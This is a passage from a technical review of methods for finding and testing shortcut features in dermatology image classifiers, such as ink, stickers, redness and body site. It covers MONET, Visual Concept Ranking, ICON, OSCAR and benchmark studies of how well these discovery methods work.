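Another objection is that the changes might reflect the generator more than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues compared two generated images instead of a generated image and a real one, so any flaw common to all generated images would appear in both. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the main differences between the images stayed the same. The red dot test also suggests that their generators leave irrelevant features unchanged. But these checks don't separate features that the generator always changes together, such as skin tone and exposure. StylEx's individual settings can help, but a single setting may still alter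 more than one feature.

People also have to notice a change and find words for it. The scores average the two dermatologists' readings, so a score of 30% could mean that both noted a feature in 30% of the pairs, or that one noted it in 60% and the other never did. DeGrave and colleagues tried to reduce bias by randomising the pairs and letting the dermatologists use their own words, but they accept that people may still miss patterns that only a machine would use. Lang and colleagues found that experts could sometimes see a change in the animated images but could not describe or explain it.

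Their panel had time to discuss only 15 of the 42 changes that passed the automatic search. One expert in each field chose them, partly by whether a change was easy to see and physiologically plausible. Selecting changes this way saves time when the aim is to find new signs of disease, but it could exclude some of the confounds that are most important to find in an audit.

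## Screening models against large lists of visual concepts

Dermatologists who examine generated image pairs have to notice a difference and then describe it. Another method starts with a list of hundreds or thousands of words for visual concepts. A program scores every image against each word and checks which scores correlate with the model's outputs. This can reveal confounds such as ink or rulers without anyone suspecting them beforehand, as long as the list includes a suitable word.

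### How a program labels images with words

The scores come from image-text models such as CLIP, which also supplied the embeddings for the classifier that Dreyer and colleagues found to rely on a red tint. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into embeddings of the same length. Training adjusts the networks so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from the embeddings of other captions.

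After training, the text network can process any word, including one that nobody has used to label a skin image. The program then measures how well the word fits the image:

similarity = (image · word) / (length of image × length of word)

If an image's embedding were (3, 4), a word at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and a word at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but each comparison still takes almost no time, so the list of words can be very long. However, there is no set similarity above which a ruler counts as present, and the scores are only as reliable as the captions the model learned from.

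### MONET

General image-text models learn from web images with captions that rarely use dermatological terms. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024) therefore trained CLIP further on 105,550 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks, and named the resulting model MONET (medical concept retriever).

MONET scores an image for ulcers by comparing how well the image matches a sentence that mentions ulcers with how well it matches the same sentence without the word. On 21 signs labelled in SkinCon, it had an average AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the original CLIP. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes it as comparable to networks trained on small sets of expert labels. SkinCon's labels vary with skin tone, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

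MONET can examine a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the malignant images and of the benign ones, then scored each concept by

score = word · (average malignant image − average benign image)

A positive score means the concept is more common among malignant images. The analysis covered more than 70,000 ISIC images and used SkinCon's 48 signs plus eight extra features, including purple ink, hair, gel and orange stickers. Ulcers and erosions, which are real signs of skin cancer, had the strongest links with malignant lesions. Orange stickers had the strongest link with benign ones.

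Chanwoo Kim explains in the Allen School account that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. This supports the earlier inference from image counts that the coloured patches came from the ISIC Archive's "Moles in children" collection.

*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, the MONET team's summary, reports that the links also differed between hospitals, most of all for redness. Redness was associated with malignant lesions in the Barcelona images and with benign ones in the Vienna images. A network trained at one hospital could therefore learn a rule about redness that is reversed at the other. Rane and colleagues' single correlation between red colour and moles could not have revealed this difference.

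### Putting names to a model's errors

Slice discovery leaves people to work out what a group of misclassified images have in common. MONET can suggest concepts that describe the group. It matches each group on which the classifier is less accurate than average with the most similar group on which the classifier is more accurate, then lists the concepts that are stronger in the less accurate group.

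The researchers tried this on a network trained on the Vienna images. Its AUC was 0.89 on other Vienna images and 0.71 on those from Barcelona. Words related to redness described several of the groups with high error rates, and in one of these groups the network classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. A network trained on the Barcelona images made the opposite mistake on the Vienna images. Words such as "pinkish" and "red" described its worst group, in which it classified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

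These opposite errors are what one would expect if each network had learned its own hospital's rule about redness. However, they come from comparing groups of images, and redness may accompany other differences between the hospitals, such as their cameras or the diseases they treat. Altering the colour of the images would test this more directly.

The researchers also tested the procedure with known confounds. They trained networks on malignant images that all showed one sign, such as crust, and benign images without it, then reversed the link in the test images. MONET ranked the right sign first in 59% of the tests and among the top three in 89%, compared with 27% and 66% for the original CLIP.

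This was a lenient test, because the sign counted as found if it appeared in the list for any of about 20 low-performing groups. If each list drew on 48 signs, random picks would put the right sign first for at least one group about a third of the time, and in the top three nearly three-quarters of the time. MONET did better than chance, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

### A list of artefacts from heat maps

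The researchers chose MONET's eight extra features in advance. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, instead used a network's heat maps to decide which artefacts to list. Their method, a variant of SpRAy, uses no image-text model.

They took a random sample of training images and made a Grad-CAM heat map for each. To separate similar patterns of behaviour, they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a heat map as a combination of coarse and fine waves. They joined each result to its image, shrank the pairs and grouped them with spectral clustering. A person then named each group and discarded the unclear ones.

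| Dataset | Dark corners | Dark borders | Rulers | Hair | Air pockets | Surgical ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| ISIC 2017 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| ISIC 2019 and 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| SynthDerm | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

SynthDerm consists of artificial images in which ink is a known confound, so its row is a check on the method, which the method passed. In the other rows, a dash means that the method didn't list the artefact, though the images may still contain it.

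Yan and colleagues concluded that, in the 2019 and 2020 images, the network often predicted melanoma from dark corners, dark borders, hair or air pockets, and a benign lesion from dark borders or rulers. Dark borders are on both lists, so the name may cover several kinds of border with different effects. The ruler result conflicts with hand counts of other ISIC images. As with GEBI's ruler group, finding a group of images that share a visible feature is weak evidence that the network relies on that feature.

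The researchers also note that the heat maps can come from a network trained only on everyday photographs. This avoids having to train a skin classifier first, but the resulting groups can't show what such a classifier has learned. The researchers later used images from the named groups to train concept vectors, with 70 examples of each artefact and 70 images without it.

### Visual Concept Ranking

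Collecting 140 images for each concept is practical for five artefacts but not for thousands of words. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-picked examples with similarity scores from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Their list combined the 20,000 most common English words with dermatological terms.

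The researchers designed Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) for large multimodal models, which accept images and text and write an answer. These models assign a probability to every possible next word. The researchers gave a model an image of a lesion and the beginning of a sentence about the diagnosis, and recorded the probability that the next word was "malignant". VCR then has four steps.

**Labelling the images.** The program calculates the similarity y_ik between each image i and each concept k.

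**Finding a concept vector.** It records the model's activations a_i in one layer as the model reaches the end of the prompt for image i. For each concept, it finds the weights w that minimise

Σ_i (a_i · w − y_ik)² + λ · |w|²

The first part makes the activations predict the similarity scores, and the second keeps the weights small. Without the second part, many sets of weights would fit perfectly, because each image produces thousands of activations and there are only hundreds of images. The program then scales the weights to a length of 1, which gives the concept vector v_k.

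**Measuring the effect.** Let S be the logarithm of the probability of "malignant". The program calculates how fast S changes when the activations move along the concept vector, averaged over N images:

ψ_k = (1/N) · Σ_i ∇S(a_i) · v_k

The gradient ∇S lists how fast S changes with each activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 0.14. A step of 0.1 along the vector would raise S by about 0.014, and so raise the probability of "malignant" by about 1.4% of its current value.

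**Testing significance.** The program repeats the calculation on bootstrap samples, made by drawing images at random from the original set with repeats allowed. A t-test checks whether a concept's average score differs from zero. With 20,000 words and the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 irrelevant words would pass by chance. The researchers therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of words, giving 0.0000025.

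The calculation took 60 to 90 seconds for 328 images on one graphics processor. Expanding the list from 500 words to 20,000 added only eight seconds, because running the model on the images takes most of the time.

The significance test is easier to pass than its threshold suggests, because a t-test becomes more sensitive with each repeat even though the images stay the same. In a chest X-ray experiment, Janizek and colleagues used 25 repeats and about 10,000 words. With those numbers, a word would pass if its average score were about 1.2 times the standard deviation between repeats. That standard deviation is roughly the uncertainty from the choice of images, so a score that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

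Screening 20,000 words yields fewer than 20,000 separate findings. The regression builds every concept vector from the activations of the same few hundred images, and this inevitably gives many words similar vectors.

### A feature that changed direction

Janizek and colleagues wanted to avoid concluding that a model relies on a feature when that feature merely correlates with the diagnosis in the auditing set. Rane and colleagues produced this kind of false alarm with an artificial lens.

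They first tested VCR on simple shapes. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo, an openly available multimodal model, to label images "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly the labels were associated with features such as red or green, square or circle, and left or right. For each copy, they measured the true effect of a feature by comparing outputs for images with and without it. Across eight pairs of features, VCR's scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects. A plain correlation between word similarity and output did slightly better, which is expected when the auditing set resembles the training set.

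Then they made the two sets disagree. One feature stayed reliable, and the other changed direction:

| Share of images with the feature | Positive, training | Negative, training | Positive, auditing | Negative, auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spurious feature | 10% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

The model should have learned to treat the spurious feature as evidence for "negative". Across 60 trained models, VCR identified this direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlational method. Both methods were right about the reliable feature in at least 98% of cases.

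The comparison strongly supports looking inside the model when the auditing set may differ from the training data, but it has two limitations. First, the researchers always counted a negative score for the spurious feature as correct. The reliable feature was enough to classify every training image correctly, so a model could have ignored the spurious one, and the correct score would then have been zero. Second, the correlational method was a simplified stand-in for MONET's audit. It used OpenCLIP and the model's outputs and did not compare groups by their error rates, so the 18% is not a measurement of MONET.

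VCR failed on position, where its scores for left versus right and top versus bottom had no significant positive correlation with the true effects. Janizek and colleagues point out that heat maps do well on this kind of feature. In skin images, the weakness could matter for artefacts defined partly by their location, such as dark corners.

### Ink on light and dark skin

Some of the same researchers had earlier found that ChatGPT-4o judged skin lesions about equally well on light and dark skin when given only a question. Adding example images with diagnoses to the prompt improved its performance on dark skin but worsened it on light skin. VCR needs a model's gradients, so it can't examine ChatGPT. The researchers found a similar pattern in one version of OpenFlamingo and studied that model instead, using the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset.

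They ran VCR separately for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. In every case except light skin with examples, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both significantly raised the probability of "malignant". Purpura and petechiae are spots of bleeding under the skin, but the images with the highest scores for these concepts showed blue or purple ink.

From this, the researchers predicted that ink would raise the model's output on dark skin with or without examples in the prompt, but on light skin only without them. To test this, they used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of light and dark skin and drew four purple dots at random places on each. The prompts with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign lesions, balanced between light and dark skin. The model's responses matched the prediction in all four cases.

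The researchers made the prediction before adding the dots, so the match is good evidence that the vectors represent something the model uses. It is weaker evidence that they represent ink, because the generated skin had no lesions and the model could have responded to the dark dots as if they were lesions. Testing dots of another colour, or ink beside a real lesion, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

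Janizek and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared on light skin because ink was distributed differently among light-skinned and dark-skinned examples, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether ink explains the change in accuracy, because every lesion in the Stanford collection had a biopsy, and ink marking the biopsy site could appear beside benign lesions as often as beside malignant ones.

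### Faces and scalps

In a larger version of OpenFlamingo, several of the words that most lowered the probability of "malignant" seemed to describe parts of the body. Again, the images with the highest scores showed what the words stood for:

| Words from VCR | What the images showed | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" | Blue or purple ink | More malignant |
| "Collar", "neck", "teeth" | Faces and necks | Less malignant |
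| "Hair" | Scalps | Less malignant |
| "Wiring" (chest X-rays) | Pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads | More abnormal |

The researchers checked the second and third rows with more generated pictures, all of light skin. The probability of "malignant" was significantly lower for skin patches placed on either faces or scalps than for plain skin.

They describe this as the model giving identical lesions lower scores on a face or scalp. These patches had no lesions either, though, so the test shows that the model responds to the surroundings but not how much they would change the score of a real melanoma. A picture of a face also differs from a close-up in distance and lighting.

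Body site is a less clear-cut confound than ink. Some skin cancers are more common on some parts of the body, so a doctor may reasonably consider location. But a model that relies on location could miss a cancer with clear signs because it is on the scalp. As with a colour cast, this reliance would be hard to detect with heat maps, and a generator would have to redraw almost the whole image to turn a scalp into a forearm.

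### Letting a model write the list

Even a dictionary may lack the right phrase for an artefact. In Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, a multimodal model writes the descriptions itself and learns from feedback which ones are useful. The training takes four steps:

1. The model describes each image 16 times, with enough randomness to produce different answers.
2. CLIP scores each description by how much better it fits its own image than other images.
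3. The program pairs descriptions that scored well with ones that scored badly.
4. Further training makes the better description in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The researchers repeated this ten times. The score for a description is

score = log [ exp(s/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) ]

where s is its similarity to its own image, s_j is its similarity to each image in the batch, including its own, and τ is 0.07. Suppose that a batch has only two images. A description with similarities of 0.35 to its own image and 0.28 to the other gets 73% of the total, for a score of −0.31. "A photograph of skin" might fit both equally well and would get 50%, or −0.69. The model therefore learns to prefer specific details.

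Training methods of this kind often change the colours of images at random, which teaches a model to ignore colour. Xiang and colleagues got slightly better results with unaltered images, so their model was not taught to ignore colour in this way. They did not test whether it would identify a colour cast.

The model learned from 1,300 unlabelled nature photographs. The researchers applied it without further training to 29,967 ISIC images, where its descriptions included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture". It received no artefact names and no labels showing which images contained patches.

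### Removing the patched images

The researchers then used the descriptions to clean the training data for a simple classifier, which diagnosed each image from its similarity to the discovered concepts. They marked images that strongly matched the patch-related concepts, removed them and retrained the classifier. Of the marked images, 95.5% had patches (precision), and they made up 83.4% of all images with patches (recall).

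They measured the benefit by pasting patches into malignant test images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. The patches caused it to classify 74.9% of these images as benign before the cleaning and 59.9% afterwards.

Xiang and colleagues relied on knowing about the patches when they chose the ten groups of concepts for filtering. They used labels showing which images came from SONIC, an ISIC Archive collection of benign lesions photographed with coloured patches. The model produced names for the artefact without help, but the researchers used the labels to find those names among the rest of its output. A developer without such labels would have to read through the concepts and recognise the suspicious ones.

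The two error rates also compare the classifier before and after cleaning, using the same trained model and the same concepts. They don't show that the ten rounds of training made the model better at finding patches.

An error rate of 59.9% is still high. The program removed 6,463 images, but at its reported precision and recall it would have missed about 1,200 patched images, enough for the classifier to learn from. Some of the remaining errors may come from the classifier reacting to an unfamiliar object. On the same measure, Nauta and colleagues' error rate fell from about 78% to 40% when they removed every patch from the training images.

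Some of the improvement may have little to do with patches. Nearly all the images the program removed were benign, so malignant lesions made up a larger share of the remaining images. That alone would make a classifier more likely to call a lesion malignant, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign images at random would show how much of the 15-point drop came from this shift in proportions.

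### Misleading names

A wrong name can make a shortcut look medically sound. Someone who saw only the word "purpura" in VCR's results might accept it, since a doctor would want to notice bleeding under the skin. The researchers recognised the ink because they looked at the images associated with the word.

The same problem arose with the simple shapes. Janizek and colleagues expected "empty" and "filled" to come out as important, but "loops" and "spots" did instead. They scored the method with these words, so its results for those shapes depend on names they chose after seeing the output. They therefore describe VCR as a way to generate hypotheses for people to check. Concept vectors can also produce false alarms, which the next section covers.

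### Features without a word

MONET's dataset audit was limited to the 56 concepts on its list. VCR's list was hundreds of times longer, but it was mostly single everyday words, and no such word describes the faint tint of one clinic's camera or the noise of a particular sensor.

Adding words would not always help, because the image-text model must also be able to detect the feature. MONET shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase fine texture. Radiologists could neither see nor describe the signals that let networks predict race from X-rays, so captions would be unlikely to mention them. Xiang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method can find only features that CLIP can recognise and the describing model can describe.

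### Access to the model

VCR needs the model's activations and gradients, which companies rarely provide. Its findings about ink come from OpenFlamingo, and a similar change in ChatGPT-4o's accuracy doesn't show that it responds to ink in the same way.

MONET's audit, like other slice discovery methods, can examine a commercial product because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. However, an auditor who relies on it alone may blame a feature that merely correlates with the product's answers. Adding or removing a feature in the images and running the product again doesn't require internal access either. An outside auditor could therefore use MONET to choose which features to test, then alter those features in the images to see which ones change the diagnosis.

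## Testing the discovery methods where the answer is known

An automated search of a real skin classifier may turn up ink and rulers, but we can't tell how many other shortcuts it missed without a complete list of them, and no such list exists for real photographs. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, explain that making a complete list of a model's weak spots would mean checking every meaningful subset of the images, which isn't practical. Without a complete list, false alarms are also hard to count, because an unexpected finding may be a real shortcut that nobody had noticed.

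Researchers can test a discovery method against a known answer by creating the shortcut themselves. They add an artefact to the training images of one class at a known rate, train a model, and see whether the method finds the artefact. They also have to confirm that the model learned to use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked this by adding the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as having the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the artefact, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class they tested.

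### Finding a shortcut without being told about it

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations of a model's output help an engineer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They planted three artefacts (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tested attribution maps, concept vectors and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

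Each attribution map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact, where 1 is a perfect match. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps from the network with the shortcut scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could have found some support in them. But maps from the clean network, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the tagged X-rays. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

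Concept vectors produced fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the list of concepts to test, but had trouble with the blur even when it was listed. If the researchers left the planted artefact off the list, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal a problem.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

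| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants rejected the shortcut model only when they knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. The medians suggest that the other explanations were of some use. Among participants who were not told about possible shortcuts, those who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated the shortcut model one point below the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer with mild doubts might still release the model.

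### Later tests of explanations

Later work has clarified why explanations fail. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple computer-drawn shapes. Instead of using human judges, they trained another network to tell from an explanation whether the model it came from had the shortcut. They trained this network on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

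Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the artefact was a small square, the judge was right 80% of the time with attribution maps, 89% with influential training images and 72% with concepts. When the artefact was noise spread over the whole image, the judge was right 72%, 80% and 74% of the time, respectively. So the explanations contained useful information, often in a form that people could not see, which shows that better methods may be possible. However, the judge had learned from dozens of models with the same shortcut. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have those models, so the result does not show that they could use this method.

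Cardozo and colleagues also found that, on their images, attribution maps made of pure noise scored 0.97 on the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues had used for known artefacts. Adebayo and colleagues had found scores near zero when they compared random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the images. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing maps within one experiment than as absolute measures of quality.

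Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined why maps from a clean network highlight an artefact. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. In the third, no training image had it. The AUC of the networks trained with the uneven watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs, which shows that they had used it.

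The researchers then made attribution maps with five methods. When a test image had the watermark, the maps typically gave that area about twice the average importance, whichever condition the network had been trained under. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. Its importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

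These results weaken any finding based only on heat maps, including some of the clusters described earlier. A group of maps that highlight rulers could come from a network that does not use rulers. Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the copyright tag on horse photographs is better supported, because they also pasted the tag onto a car and saw the classifier's prediction change. Clark and colleagues ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, so maps that keep this distinction might do better.

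They also tested a confound that affects the whole image, as a colour cast does, by darkening half the animal pictures and brightening half the vehicle pictures in the training set. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the class. Yet with four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in darkened and brightened images when the network had learned the shortcut.

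### ICON: dividing up the variation

Concept methods can also raise false alarms, as Rane and colleagues showed in an experiment with an artificial microscope lens. They designed ICON, published in August 2026, to avoid such errors. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the other listed concepts and the diagnosis, whereas a probe tests whether a concept can be read from those activations.

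ICON starts with two tables that have one row per image. One contains the layer's activations, and the other contains the concepts and the diagnosis. ICON then uses partial least squares to find a weighted mix of activations and a weighted mix of concepts that rise and fall together as strongly as possible. It records this pair, subtracts it from both tables and repeats the search until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association between the tables.

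ICON then divides the variation in each mix of activations among the concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight in the pair and assigns that concept all the variation it can explain. Each later concept is assigned only the additional variation it explains. Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 50% of the variation, the lens alone explains 30%, and together they explain 52%. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON assigns 50% to the diagnosis and 2% to the lens, and leaves the other 48% unexplained.

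The order affects how much each concept gets. If the lens had the larger weight in this example, it would get 30% and the diagnosis 22%. No calculation can determine which concept should get the shared part, so Rane and colleagues chose a rule that reduces false alarms. As a result, ICON may give little credit to a real shortcut that overlaps with a stronger concept. Ink and rulers, for instance, both tend to appear beside suspicious lesions.

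### The planted lens

To test whether ICON tracks the strength of a shortcut, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on ISIC 2019 images, with the lens on 0% to 90% of the melanomas. The share ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. The researchers also compared each network's balanced accuracy on test images with the lens at its training rate and on images without it. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points at a training rate of 10% to 7.0 points at 90%. A share of 43% therefore does not mean that 43% of the diagnoses depended on the lens.

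All ten networks were examined on the same auditing set, in which only 10% of the melanomas had the lens. This small overlap made it easier to separate the lens from the diagnosis. A set in which nearly every melanoma had the lens would have been a harder test of whether ICON misses real shortcuts.

ICON also avoided false alarms. In the earlier test on the clean network, it gave the lens less than 1%, while the probe gave it up to 12%. The researchers then added a timestamp to some of the images with the lens and examined a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON gave the timestamp less than 1%, even when the timestamp nearly always appeared with the lens. One concept-vector method gave it about 9%, and another varied between 0.5% and 11% across similar auditing sets.

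### A simulation with 100 concepts

The lens experiment shows which concepts should score zero, but not what the other concepts should score. To find those scores, Rane and colleagues used a simulator that draws simple images of coloured shapes. They could change one concept at a time and measure how much a layer's activations varied. Of the 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images. Another 60 had no effect but were each correlated with one of those 15, and the remaining 25 also had no effect.

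The researchers compared ICON with seven other methods on 90 trained networks. These were a linear probe, two concept-vector methods and four standard statistical measures. The error is the share of the total importance that a method gives to the wrong concepts:

| Layer | ICON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
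| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Much of ICON's improvement came from ignoring irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, while ICON's barely changed. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images. The closest competitor needed about 5,000 to match it in the layer before the output.

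ICON still misplaced about a third of the importance in the earliest of these layers. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because Rane and colleagues defined the correct answer as a share of variation, which is what ICON calculates. Probes and concept vectors measure other things, and the researchers acknowledge that this adds to those methods' errors. A concept can also account for a large share of the variation in an inner layer without the model relying on it. Two layers before the output, most of the true importance belonged to concepts that had almost no effect on the final answer.

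### The unexplained share

Unlike the other methods, ICON reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. In principle, a developer can treat a large unexplained share as a sign that the list may be missing a shortcut. But the share can also be large because the network represents a listed concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture, and ICON does not distinguish between these two causes.

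In the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every inner layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas. The second network's share was lower because the lens was on the list and explained part of its output. But the clean network had a large unexplained share without the planted shortcut, so a large share is not by itself a sign of a hidden shortcut. A better test would leave the lens off the list and check whether the unexplained share grows with the strength of the shortcut.

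Researchers can sometimes check a finding from real data by retraining the model. When Rane and colleagues applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, ICON identified the patient's sex as the main influence on the output. They then trained another network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (guessing would give 50%). The drop supports ICON's finding but doesn't show whether ICON missed other shortcuts.

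### OSCAR: comparing three models

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is designed to locate shortcuts within an image, even ones people can't see. It requires a label for the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and three models: the one being examined, one trained on the same task with data balanced for that attribute, and one trained to predict the attribute.

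The program makes attribution maps for all three models and divides each map into regions. It ranks the regions in each image by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, and measures the correlation between what is left. A high correlation means the model under examination differs from the balanced model by relying more on the regions that reveal the attribute. Another map shows which regions contribute most to the correlation.

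Achara and colleagues tested this by skewing real data instead of planting an object. In one set of 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. OSCAR's correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for these X-rays, and 0.85 to 0.97 for a similar test in which hair colour went with gender in photographs of faces. As the researchers weakened the shortcut by making the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. A probe's results hardly changed, as it still predicted gender almost perfectly from one of the face networks, with an AUC of 0.98 for the most skewed data and 0.97 for balanced data.

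Because OSCAR uses attribution maps, it could inherit their tendency to highlight whatever stands out. Comparing three models on the same images should reduce this problem, since a striking object would affect the balanced model's maps too. However, OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This assumption is reasonable for chest X-rays and might hold for black frames, but not for rulers or colour casts.

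### Counting the misses of methods that group errors

Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark called SpotCheck to test slice discovery, the search for groups of images with many errors. Its networks classify computer-drawn pictures by whether they contain a square. To create a weak spot, they mislabelled every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The networks then classified about 99% of other pictures correctly, but almost none of this kind.

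Plumb and colleagues, who developed PlaneSpot, tested four methods on 100 networks with one to three weak spots each. They counted a group proposed by a method as correct if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to one weak spot, and a weak spot as found if correct groups covered at least 80% of it. They then repeated the test on photographs from a large public collection, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

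| Method | Weak spots found, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Weak spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the weak spots in photographs. The methods generally did worse when a network had several weak spots, and often merged two of them into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined weak spots, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras". An audit of a skin classifier could face both problems, since the classifier may use several artefacts, some of which may matter only in combination with a particular diagnosis.

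There is no false-discovery column for photographs because a network trained on real pictures may have weak spots that nobody planted. If a method reports a weak spot that wasn't planted, the researchers can't tell whether it is real or a false alarm. Weak spots made with wrong labels may also differ from those that a shortcut causes, because a shortcut's weak spots would be less extreme if the network also used the lesion.

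### Subtle, overlapping and unlisted confounds

Most planted artefacts are easy to see and have sharp edges, like the tag, the watermark and the lens. The blur was less obvious, and Adebayo and colleagues' methods had the most trouble detecting it. Researchers usually plant one artefact at a time, although Plumb and colleagues found that the search gets harder when a model has more weak spots. In tests of concept methods, the planted artefact is usually on the list of concepts the method checks.

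A colour cast could be difficult in all three ways. It can be faint, it changes the colour of the lesion itself, and a list of concepts may have no suitable word for it. Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment comes close to testing a colour cast, but it used large changes and pictures of animals and vehicles. Pahde and colleagues' methods for grouping images found extra brightness in chest X-rays, but the researchers had added it themselves and so knew it was there.

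Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tinted small pictures of clothing according to the type of garment. Their networks learned to use the tint, and accuracy fell sharply when it no longer matched the garment. The researchers used this benchmark to test ways of correcting a network, so their results don't show whether a discovery method would have found the tint.

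A closer test for dermatology would add a tint no stronger than the colour differences between real cameras, without telling the people running the search. Skin photographs from several clinics already contain colour differences that nobody has catalogued, though, so a search that reported a tint other than the added one might still be right.

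## Correcting the model after a confound is found

Correcting a model is the last step of an audit and also tests its findings. If a network relies on coloured patches, a correction that targets them should make its diagnoses less sensitive to them. Nauta and colleagues found this when they retrained their network on images without patches.

The test is inconclusive in either direction. A treatment can fail because it is too weak, even if the audit was right. It can also succeed by making the network ignore much more than the suspected feature, which leaves the real cause uncertain. As *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* points out, a network that stops using a shortcut loses an unfair advantage on images where the shortcut still gives the right answer, so a small drop in accuracy on ordinary test images may not be a real loss.

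Researchers can change the training images, penalise the network during training for using the confound, or edit the internal activations of a finished network.

### Adding artefacts to the training images

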